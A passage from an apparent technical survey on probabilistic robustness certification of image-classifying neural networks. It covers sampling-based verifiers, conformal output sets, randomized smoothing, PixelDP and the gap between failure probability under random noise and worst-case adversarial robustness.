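These radii certify different things. CROWN rules out every failure within its radius, PROVEN bounds the probability of failure under random noise, and randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original network. Only the comparison with CROWN shows what sampling adds to a linear bound. Marzari and colleagues report that the advantage from sampling shrinks as the deterministic ranges get tighter.

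On 173 competition instances from 2022 and 2023, adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN produced "safe" verdicts on all eight instances that α,β-CROWN alone had left undecided, six of them on TinyImageNet. It also cut the total time on the two image benchmarks by about 70%. On the rest, both versions returned the same numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts. On one MNIST image, PT-LiRPA's output ranges also contained the exact ranges for all ten classes. These results are encouraging, but a wrong certificate can occur only where the gradient attack misses a failure, and these benchmarks may contain few such cases. The 2025 benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples would be a better test.

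### Output sets from conformal inference

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so a single output can contain millions of scores. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates a set that contains all these scores at once. It uses conformal inference, which builds prediction sets from ranked samples.

1. Run the network on some random perturbations. For each output coordinate, record the average and the largest deviation from it.
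2. Run it on m new perturbations, the calibration set. Divide each coordinate's deviation by the largest one from step 1, and take the maximum over all coordinates as that perturbation's calibration score.
3. Sort the calibration scores and pick the ℓ-th smallest.
4. Multiply each coordinate's largest deviation from step 1 by this score. The results are the half-widths of a box around the average output.

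A new perturbation's output falls inside the box exactly when its score is no larger than the ℓ-th smallest of the m calibration scores. Coverage, the share of perturbations for which this happens, depends on the calibration set and follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, coverage is at least 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. Choosing ℓ = m gives Wilks's limit. Because one score summarises the whole output, the guarantee needs no union bound over millions of coordinates.

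A box is a poor fit when the outputs vary together. Hashemi and colleagues therefore build a surrogate, a second model whose possible outputs they know exactly, and calibrate only the difference between the two models. Adding the resulting error box to the surrogate's output set gives a set for the original network with the same coverage. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues used a small trained network or a linear model as the surrogate in an earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. The newer method runs the original network and, after compressing the outputs to fewer dimensions, moves each one to a nearby point in the convex hull of a few thousand sampled outputs. The hull is the surrogate's output set by construction, and the surrogate needs no training.

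A pixel counts as robust if, throughout the final set, its original class scores higher than every other class.

| Dataset | Parameters | Output scores | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| OCTA-500 eye scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid street scenes | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
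| Cityscapes street scenes (box only) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

α,β-CROWN and the reachability tool NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks. The sets seem valid and fairly tight. On one CamVid image, only about three in a million new samples fell outside, and the ranges of those samples were on average about half as wide as the certified ones.

Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under *all* allowed perturbations, but their certificate covers only 99% or 99.9% of random ones. With the Cityscapes settings (m = 921, ℓ = 920), the running example would count as robust if at most one calibration sample failed, which happens in about 1 in 18 runs.

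The same difference affects their comparison with randomized smoothing on Cityscapes. Conformal inference left fewer than 0.1% of pixels undecided, while two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. The smoothing certificates apply to a smoothed network, but they hold for every perturbation in an L2 ball. The conformal guarantees assume that the perturbation is drawn uniformly from the ball. If colour values run from 0 to 1, such a draw typically changes each of the 6.3 million values by less than a tenth of a step on the 255-step scale, even at the largest radius, 0.82. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, and suggest a version of conformal inference that allows for other distributions as future work.

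Scenario optimization is an earlier method of the same kind. The goal is to find the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains the output with probability at least 1 − θ. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) explains that the scenario approach replaces this probabilistic condition with the requirement that the set contain the outputs of N random samples. The number of samples needed depends on how many parameters of the set the optimiser can adjust. Under a bound that Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 for convex problems, 99% coverage with 99% confidence requires 459 samples for one adjustable parameter and 662 for two, the same numbers as for one-sided and two-sided tolerance limits.

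## What a small failure probability says about a deliberate attacker

Suppose a sampling test has shown, with confidence 1 − δ, that fewer than one random perturbation in a thousand makes a network fail. An attacker's chance of success can still be higher than one in a thousand, because attackers search for failures instead of drawing perturbations at random. Applying the test's bound to an attacker would require assuming that an attacker's perturbation is no more likely to cause a failure than a random one, which is false in general.

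In the running example, random perturbations cause a failure once in 200 tries on average. A gradient attack reaches the failing corner from any starting point in the half of the square where x1 + x2 is positive, so an attacker who picks starting points at random needs to try only two on average.

In the variant with p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, where the constant is 1.99998, random search would take 20 billion tries on average, but the gradient attack would still need only two starting points. The amount of computation the attack needs depends on whether the score slopes towards the failing region, and hardly at all on the region's size.

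The function h(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8) from the previous section is flat on 99.5% of the square, and a gradient attack that starts in the flat region makes no progress. But an attacker who has the weights can run an exact verifier, which immediately finds the corner where h is negative. A small failure probability p therefore limits only attackers who cannot do much better than random guessing.

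### Why rare failures can be close in high dimensions

When a network has thousands of inputs, a failure can be extremely rare under random noise even though a very small deliberate change would cause it. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of the n = 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise vector typically has length σ√n, or about 55σ, but its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only σ, however large n is.

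Now suppose the network fails on a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the image. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, so

p = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. For d = 5σ this gives p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷. Random noise needs about 3.5 million tries to cross the boundary, but an attacker who moves straight towards it needs a change only 9% as long as the typical noise.

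| Failure probability | Distance to the nearest failure | Share of the typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3σ | 4% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5σ | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9σ | 14% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 14.9σ | 27% |
| 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | 55.4σ | 100% |

p would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ to keep failures as far from the input as the noise typically reaches. No sampling test can establish a failure probability anywhere near that small.

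Uniform noise in an L∞ ball of radius ε behaves the same way. If the score depends equally on all 3,072 values, the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of 32ε but can reach 3,072ε. If the boundary is five standard deviations away, at 160ε, p is again about 3 × 10⁻⁷. An attacker can reach it by changing every value by 0.052ε, about a twentieth of the allowed change.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

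The half-space is a good approximation near a typical image, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this approximation to predict the distance to the nearest failure from the error rate in noise. If 1% of perturbations fail at σ = 0.1, the predicted distance is 0.23, while the noise has a typical length of 5.54 on CIFAR-10.

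They tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. For most images, the distance to that failure was close to the prediction. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, whose failures were farther away than predicted.

In one test, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The noise had σ = 0.08 and a typical length of 31. Under the half-space model, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong class, needed a change of only 0.024.

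The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives part of this result without assuming a flat boundary. If a failing region of any shape has probability p < ½ under the noise, then at least half of all *noisy* images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. For p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, this distance is 5σ. For a given p, a half-space keeps failures as far from the noisy images as possible.

The theorem does not cover the original image. A network that fails only at distances above about 59σ would also have a p of around 3 × 10⁻⁷, even though its nearest failure would be farther from the original than the noise typically reaches. Conversely, a tiny failing region right next to the image might add almost nothing to p. Ford and colleagues also found a real network that does not fit the half-space pattern. Adversarial training improved this MNIST network's resistance to small perturbations but not to noise.

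A noise test is therefore better at showing that a network is insecure than that it is secure. Ford and colleagues argue that a network that makes errors in noise is already insecure, and they found noise tests useful for exposing bad defences. Several published defences that made standard attacks fail only by making gradients uninformative did not improve robustness to noise either. But finding no errors in a noise test is weak evidence of security because, as the table above shows, failures can lie close to the input even when p is far too small to measure.

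Ordinary test errors are also a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), test errors on a controlled image problem clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images harder, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial examples, which fits the link Ford and colleagues describe.

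### What it would take to rule out every failure

If the score can change only at a limited rate, samples also give information about the inputs between them. The score is Lipschitz with constant L if the scores of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. If a sample has score s, then no input closer to it than s/L fails. If the balls of radius s/L around the samples, using each sample's own score, cover the whole perturbation set, the property holds for every input in the set, including any that an attacker might choose.

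In the running example, L = 2 for the L∞ distance, because moving each coordinate by at most r changes their sum by at most 2r. The unperturbed input has a score of 1.8, so this one sample rules out failures at every radius below 1.8/2 = 0.9, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

Usually L is too large for one sample to be enough, and the number needed then grows exponentially with the input dimension n. An L∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with 2ⁿ corners, and any two corners are 2ε apart. A sample whose safe radius is slightly less than ε can cover at most one corner, so covering the whole ball takes at least 2ⁿ samples, or about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. For L2 balls, comparing volumes gives a smaller but still impractical number. If each sample has a safe radius of 0.99ε, at least 2.6 × 10¹³ are needed. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so covering the cube with cubes a tenth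 as wide takes 100,000 samples, which is feasible.

The Lipschitz constant also links p to the worst case directly. If an input scores below −Lr, every input within r of it fails as well. Even at a corner of the cube, these inputs make up at least (r/2ε)ⁿ of the volume. So a bound of

p < (r/2ε)ⁿ

proves that no score is below −Lr. In the running example with r = 0.1, showing that p is below 0.0025 would rule out scores below −0.2. With 3,072 inputs and r = ε, p would have to be below 10⁻⁹²⁵.

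The Lipschitz constant also needs a proof. An earlier method by Weng and colleagues estimated it from sampled gradients and used the estimate to predict a radius without failures, but Webb and colleagues point out that this radius was often larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. The probabilistic Lipschitz property of Mangal and colleagues does not help either, because it allows exceptions that an attacker can target. Randomized smoothing avoids the covering problem by replacing the network with a smoothed classifier whose class probabilities cannot change quickly as the input changes.

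### When the failure probability is the right measure

The researchers who developed these methods were mostly concerned with threats other than a deliberate attacker. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk. Their example is a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly make some errors, so the manufacturer needs to know how often. They concede that with "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the closest failure may matter more. Zhao similarly links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

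A failure probability fits established practice in safety engineering. Engineers rate continuously running systems, such as flight control, by failures per hour, and systems that act on demand, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, by probability of failure per demand. At its strictest level, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires that an on-demand function fail less than once in 10,000 demands on average. Baluta and colleagues cite proposals for similar limits on the perception systems of self-driving cars.

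Converting p into such a rate requires a model of the whole system. A car's camera network that processes 30 frames a second with p = 10⁻⁶ per frame would fail about once every nine hours if the noise were independent between frames. Whether a failure on a single frame matters depends on the rest of the car. Zhao therefore treats safety as a property of the system, and wants the test perturbations to match those the system encounters in operation.

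A small p also protects against attackers who can only guess. An attacker who submits q random perturbations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^q, and needs 1/p tries on average. If the system in the running example locked users out after five attempts, a guesser would have a 2.5% chance of success.

Few attackers have to guess, however, even without access to the weights. If the system returns scores, the attacker can change one input value at a time and measure how the score changes. For the half-space with p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a linear score, the attacker can find the full gradient with 3,073 queries, whereas guessing takes 3.5 million. If the system returns only a class, the attacker can start from an image of another class and move along the decision boundary towards the original image. The 1/p estimate applies only if the attacker cannot learn from earlier answers.

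In their 2019 paper on counting, Baluta and colleagues note that training is a random process, so some failures are unsurprising and their number is more informative than their existence. In the PROVERO paper, they add that attack results depend on the attack used and go out of date as attacks improve, while exact tools may not finish on large networks. A sampling test avoids both problems, but it is useful for comparing resistance to attack only if networks that fail less often under sampling are also harder to attack.

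### How well sampling predicts attack distances

Baluta and colleagues tested this with adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still finds failures to be rare (here with θ = η = 0.001). For 25 images on each of 38 networks, they compared it with the smallest perturbation an attack needed to succeed, using PGD for L∞ distances and the Carlini–Wagner attack for L2 distances. The linear correlation across images, averaged over the networks, was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for Carlini–Wagner.

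The correlations vary widely between networks. For the five ImageNet networks, the ones ERAN could not handle, the mean correlations were only 0.72 and 0.65. The lowest value was 0.39, for Carlini–Wagner on a large MNIST network with certified training. Baluta and colleagues report that every correlation is significant at the 1% level, but this can't be right for 0.39 if it rests on 25 images, because unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time.

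A high correlation within one network means that PROVERO can help identify which *images* are easier to attack on that network, but hardness can still be far from the attack distance. For a linear MNIST classifier that weights all 784 pixels equally, hardness is about 16 times the distance to the nearest failure for every image, yet the correlation is perfect.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of different networks. Correlations within individual networks cannot support this, because the ratio between hardness and distance can differ between networks. Suppose a second classifier depends on only one pixel, so that its hardness is almost equal to the distance. If the first classifier has a hardness of 0.16 and the second 0.10, the first ranks as more robust, even though an attacker can defeat it with a change of 0.01 per pixel and the second withstands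 changes up to about 0.10. A direct test would compare average hardness with average attack distance across many networks.

### Training for noise and training for attacks

If resistance to noise led to resistance to attacks, networks trained to resist either one should also resist the other. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all. They argued that adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbations an attack can find, sacrifices too much accuracy to guard against a few rare events.

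Their method draws random perturbations of each training image and minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction θ of perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, the resulting network classified 88.55% of test images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.32% for an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was also higher, at 93.82% against 84.38%. But under a PGD attack its accuracy was only 0.71%, compared with 1.25% for an ordinary network and 47.07% for the adversarially trained one.

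Robey and colleagues also prove that, for a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness to a share 1 − θ of perturbations vanishes as the number of inputs grows, for any fixed θ above zero, but not for θ = 0. The half-space geometry explains why. With 3,072 inputs, a linear classifier is right on 99% of an L2 ball if its boundary is only 4% of the radius from the centre. Because the required margin is so small, the requirement reduces accuracy very little but also gives little protection against an attacker.

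*PRBench* compares 13 training methods on 229 networks. The table gives some of its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of radius 0.03. The "all images" column is the product of the two columns before it. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct images that withstand 99% of noise | As a share of all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
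|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | about 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | about 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 44.01% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |

AT-PR runs several attacks on each training image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region in which the model fails on every input.

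Averaged over the images that each network classifies correctly, the noise-trained network withstands 99.12% of perturbations and the adversarially trained one 99.63%. Their accuracies under attack are roughly 0% and 46%, a difference that a noise test alone would hardly reveal. A weak attack can also be misleading. The CVaR network classified 41.79% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack, but none under Carlini–Wagner.

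*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training gives resistance to noise "for free", but that training on noise does not give resistance to adversarial attacks. The second claim is well supported, but the first depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* excludes images that a network misclassifies before any noise is added, and presents this as a correction to the evaluation code of Robey and colleagues. This favours adversarially trained networks, which misclassify more images to begin with. When all images are counted, the adversarially trained network comes last in the table. It does better when the noise is much stronger than in training. At radius 0.12, it keeps 94.85% of its correct predictions on average, against 70.48% for the noise-trained network, a lead large enough to outweigh its lower accuracy.

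Adversarially trained networks also lose more of their resistance to noise on new data. It drops by 11.4 percentage points from training images to test images, compared with 4.8 points for uniform-noise training. Adversarial training is also slower, taking 30 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3, and AT-PR takes 160.

The newest method gives up some worst-case robustness for more resistance to noise. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate adversarial examples randomly, favouring those that are close to the original and have high loss, then give the most extreme examples less weight. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their network scored 80.62% on robustness to noise at the largest scale tested, compared with 77.03% for ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%.

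The weighting is probably too weak to have much effect, although Zhang and colleagues credit it for much of the gain. With their suggested smoothing factor of 0.001, an example with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with no loss. On this network, the method reached 79.81% without the weighting, so most of the improvement came from how it generates examples.

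## How randomized smoothing turns a probability into a worst-case guarantee

If the inputs on which a network fails form a half-space, the distance to the nearest failure is d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p), where p is the failure probability under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF. For a real network, this distance is only an estimate because the shape of the failing region is unknown. Randomized smoothing uses the same formula to give a guarantee for a smoothed version of the network, not for the original network.

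The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and outputs the class that the base classifier is most likely to return. Call this class A, and let pA be a lower bound on its probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if pA is above ½, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within an L2 distance of

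R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

from x. The base classifier can be a network of any size and architecture, since the theorem assumes nothing about it.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the base classifier. Suppose the running example also failed on a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.1, 0). The original network would fail at a distance of only 0.09. With σ = 1/3, the disc and the half-plane beyond x1 + x2 = 1.8 have a combined probability of about 0.0005, so pA is 0.9995 and R is about 1.10. The disc lies well inside this radius, so the smoothed classifier passes every input in the disc. An operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network gets no protection from the certificate.

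### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an attacker shifts the input from x to x + v. The analyst knows only that the base classifier returns A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the base classifier that meets this condition but returns A least often on noisy copies of x + v.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, shows how to construct it. To build a region with a fixed probability under one distribution and the smallest possible probability under another, add points in order of the ratio of the second density to the first, starting with the lowest. For Gaussian noise around x and around x + v, this ratio at a point z is

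exp(vᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²)).

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v. The worst-case region for A is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v.

For this half-space to have probability pA around x, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖v‖, and the probability of A drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ).

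This probability stays above ½ as long as ‖v‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). No other base classifier with the same pA does worse, so the bound holds for all of them.

Moderate probabilities are therefore enough for a worst-case guarantee. With pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58, however many inputs the network has. Smoothing limits how quickly the class probabilities can change, so the samples do not need to cover the perturbation set. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, so its value at one input bounds its value at every nearby input.

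In the running example, the failing region under Gaussian noise really is a half-space. The sum x1 + x2 has a standard deviation of σ√2, so pA = Φ(1.8/(σ√2)) and

R = σ × 1.8/(σ√2) = 1.8/√2 ≈ 1.273.

The noise level cancels, and the certified radius equals the true L2 distance to the nearest failure.

### How sampling limits the radius

For a real network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called CERTIFY:

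1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run it on N = 100,000 new noisy copies, count how often it returns the guessed class, and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for pA with error probability δ = 0.001.
3. If the limit is above ½, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new samples to avoid selection bias.

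If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is δ^(1/N), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. No input can get a larger certificate at these settings, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The maximum radius grows very slowly with more samples. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing samples, and 5σ takes 24 million. Many recent papers, including *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), use only 10,000 samples, which limits the radius to 3.20σ.

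With sampling, the noise level no longer cancels in the running example. The table shows a typical run with 100,000 samples.

| σ | Noisy copies that fail | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1/3 | 7 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 10,154 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 44,936 | 1.15 |

At σ = 0.1, the radius reaches its limit of 3.81σ. At σ = 10, the statistical error in pA is small, but the formula multiplies its effect on the radius by σ.

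### A worst-case claim with a statistical error

The certificate covers every perturbation shorter than R, including one that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the weights. The probability δ accounts only for randomness in the verifier's own samples, which can make the algorithm return a wrong class or too large a radius in at most one run in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the guarantee allows up to ten wrong certificates on average.

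A deployed classifier may receive an input that an attacker has already changed. If that input has a certified radius of R and the original lies within that distance, the classifier still assigns both the same class. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, suggest that a system could act only on predictions with a large enough certified radius and leave the rest to a person.

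Even an ordinary prediction requires sampling, because the smoothed classifier is defined by exact probabilities that have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and abstains unless the leading class is significantly ahead of the runner-up. If 100 votes are split between two classes, the leader needs at least 67 at δ = 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the algorithm abstained on 12% of images with n = 100, 4% with n = 1,000 and 1% with n = 10,000.

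An attacker can exploit this rule. Near the edge of the certified radius, the probability of A may be barely above ½, so a perturbation slightly shorter than R can make the algorithm abstain most of the time. The algorithm would still return a wrong class with probability at most δ, but frequent abstention could itself be a successful attack in an application that needs an answer every time, such as steering a car.

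With n = 100, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

### Accuracy and the choice of noise level

Noise also hides details that the classifier needs. An ordinary network performs poorly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. Another approach, denoised smoothing, puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem applies unchanged, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Recent versions use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, as the denoiser.

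Smoothing still causes large losses of accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 88.6% for BEiT-large without smoothing. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that a BEiT classifier of the same size with a diffusion denoiser reaches 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Sun and colleagues' results show how this accuracy depends on σ for a diffusion-denoised classifier on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 samples per image.

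| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.20σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The original proof doesn't allow this, because an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. They prove that σ only needs to stay constant within the certified radius. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second classifies the image using that σ and certifies a radius for its prediction. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certification takes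 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

The benefit is smaller than the comparison with earlier adaptive methods suggests. On ImageNet, the fixed noise level σ = 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than the adaptive method at every reported radius up to 1.5. At radius 2.0, which is beyond the sampling limit for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 24.0% with a fixed σ of 1 and 17.0% with the adaptive method. The adaptive method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range.

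### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) obtain the strongest results at larger radii in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A denoiser that misestimates the noise produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

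The table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unperturbed images in parentheses. The CIFAR-10 figures for 2019 are the ones Hedayatnia and colleagues list for comparison.

| Work | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43% (75%) | 22% (66%) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) |
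| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 45.3% (70.5%) | not given here | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% confidence interval for their 64% runs from about 54% to 73%. Sampling error could easily explain their five-point lead over an earlier fine-tuned diffusion method, but not the improvement since 2019. On CIFAR-10, where they tested 500 images, most of the progress is at larger radii. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, still has the higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (63.4%).

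Deterministic methods are catching up with randomized smoothing at small radii. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, so a single run gives a certificate without sampling error. On CIFAR-10, its largest network classifies 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly and certifies 68.6% at a radius of 0.28. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% at 0.25, but with only 75.2% accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, far below the best smoothed classifiers.

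### Why L∞ certificates shrink with dimension

All these radii are L2 distances. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA has a smoothed version whose prediction changes. The L2 ball of radius R is therefore the largest region that can be certified from pA alone. An L∞ ball of radius r has corners at an L2 distance of r√n from its center, where n is the number of input values, so it fits inside the certified ball only if r is at most R/√n.

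For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so an L2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the commonly used L∞ ball of radius 8/255. At an L2 radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' adaptive method has a certified accuracy of only 8.8%. On one of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of images robust at the L∞ radius of 8/255, which is about four times as high.

ImageNet is harder still. Its images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so √n is 388, and an L2 radius of 1.0 is too small to cover a change of 1/255 to every colour value. Certifying changes of up to 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that requires σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of the colour values.

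Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. If an image's width and height grow fourfold, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and R can be four times as large. But √n also grows fourfold, so the L∞ radius, R/√n, stays the same.

Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. Laplace noise gives certificates in the L1 norm. But Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest L∞ radius that can be certified still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The smoothed classifier may be robust over a larger L∞ ball, but proving it would take more information about the network than its class probabilities under noise.

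### PixelDP and PROVERO's test of it

Lecuyer and colleagues developed PixelDP, the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a year before the tight bound. It uses differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. PixelDP treats the image as the database and adds noise to the input or to an early layer. For any two images x and x′ within distance L of each other, and any set S of outputs, this ensures that

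P(output for x is in S) ≤ eᵃ P(output for x′ is in S) + b.

The numbers a and b depend on the noise level and the distance L. The predicted class cannot change within distance L if its average score under noise is greater than e²ᵃ times the next-highest average score, plus (1 + eᵃ)b.

This guarantee is valid but loose. In the running example with exact probabilities and σ = 1, the best choice of a and b certifies a radius of about 0.39, compared with 1.273 from the tight bound. With Gaussian noise, PixelDP's formula cannot certify a radius larger than about 0.57σ, however high the top probability is. Lecuyer and colleagues reported about 60% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

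Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to test a PixelDP network on 25 random CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they computed PixelDP's certified L2 radius from 25 noise draws, then sampled perturbations uniformly from larger balls. This experiment produced the reported limit of 1% failures at five times the certified radius (2% with the tolerance included). Each test used about 20,750 samples and took about 25 minutes, because every sample required 25 runs of the network.

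PixelDP's certificate rules out every failure inside the smaller ball, while PROVERO bounds only the share of failures in the larger one, so this result does not extend the certificate to five times its radius. For example, if the network failed everywhere in a half-space that began just outside the certified radius, that half-space would contain only about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ of the larger ball's volume in 3,072 dimensions. PROVERO would almost certainly return "yes", but an attacker could cause a failure with a perturbation barely longer than the certified radius.

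Attacks can find adversarial examples beyond the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues ran a gradient attack on one of their smoothed ImageNet classifiers, using images that it had classified correctly and certified. The attack succeeded on 17% of these images within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice the radius.

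## The choice of input distribution and other assumptions behind a certificate

The running example's failure probability p depends on the input distribution. It is 0.5% when the perturbations are uniform on the square. For the same network, Gaussian noise with the same variance in each coordinate (a standard deviation of about 0.58) raises p to about 1.4%. Nearly all of these failures lie outside the square, and discarding the draws that land outside it lowers p to about 0.08%.

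Dependence between the coordinates matters even more. If x1 and x2 are each uniform on [−1, 1] but always move together, as neighbouring pixels do when the light changes, p rises to 5%. If they always move in opposite directions, their sum is always zero, so p = 0.

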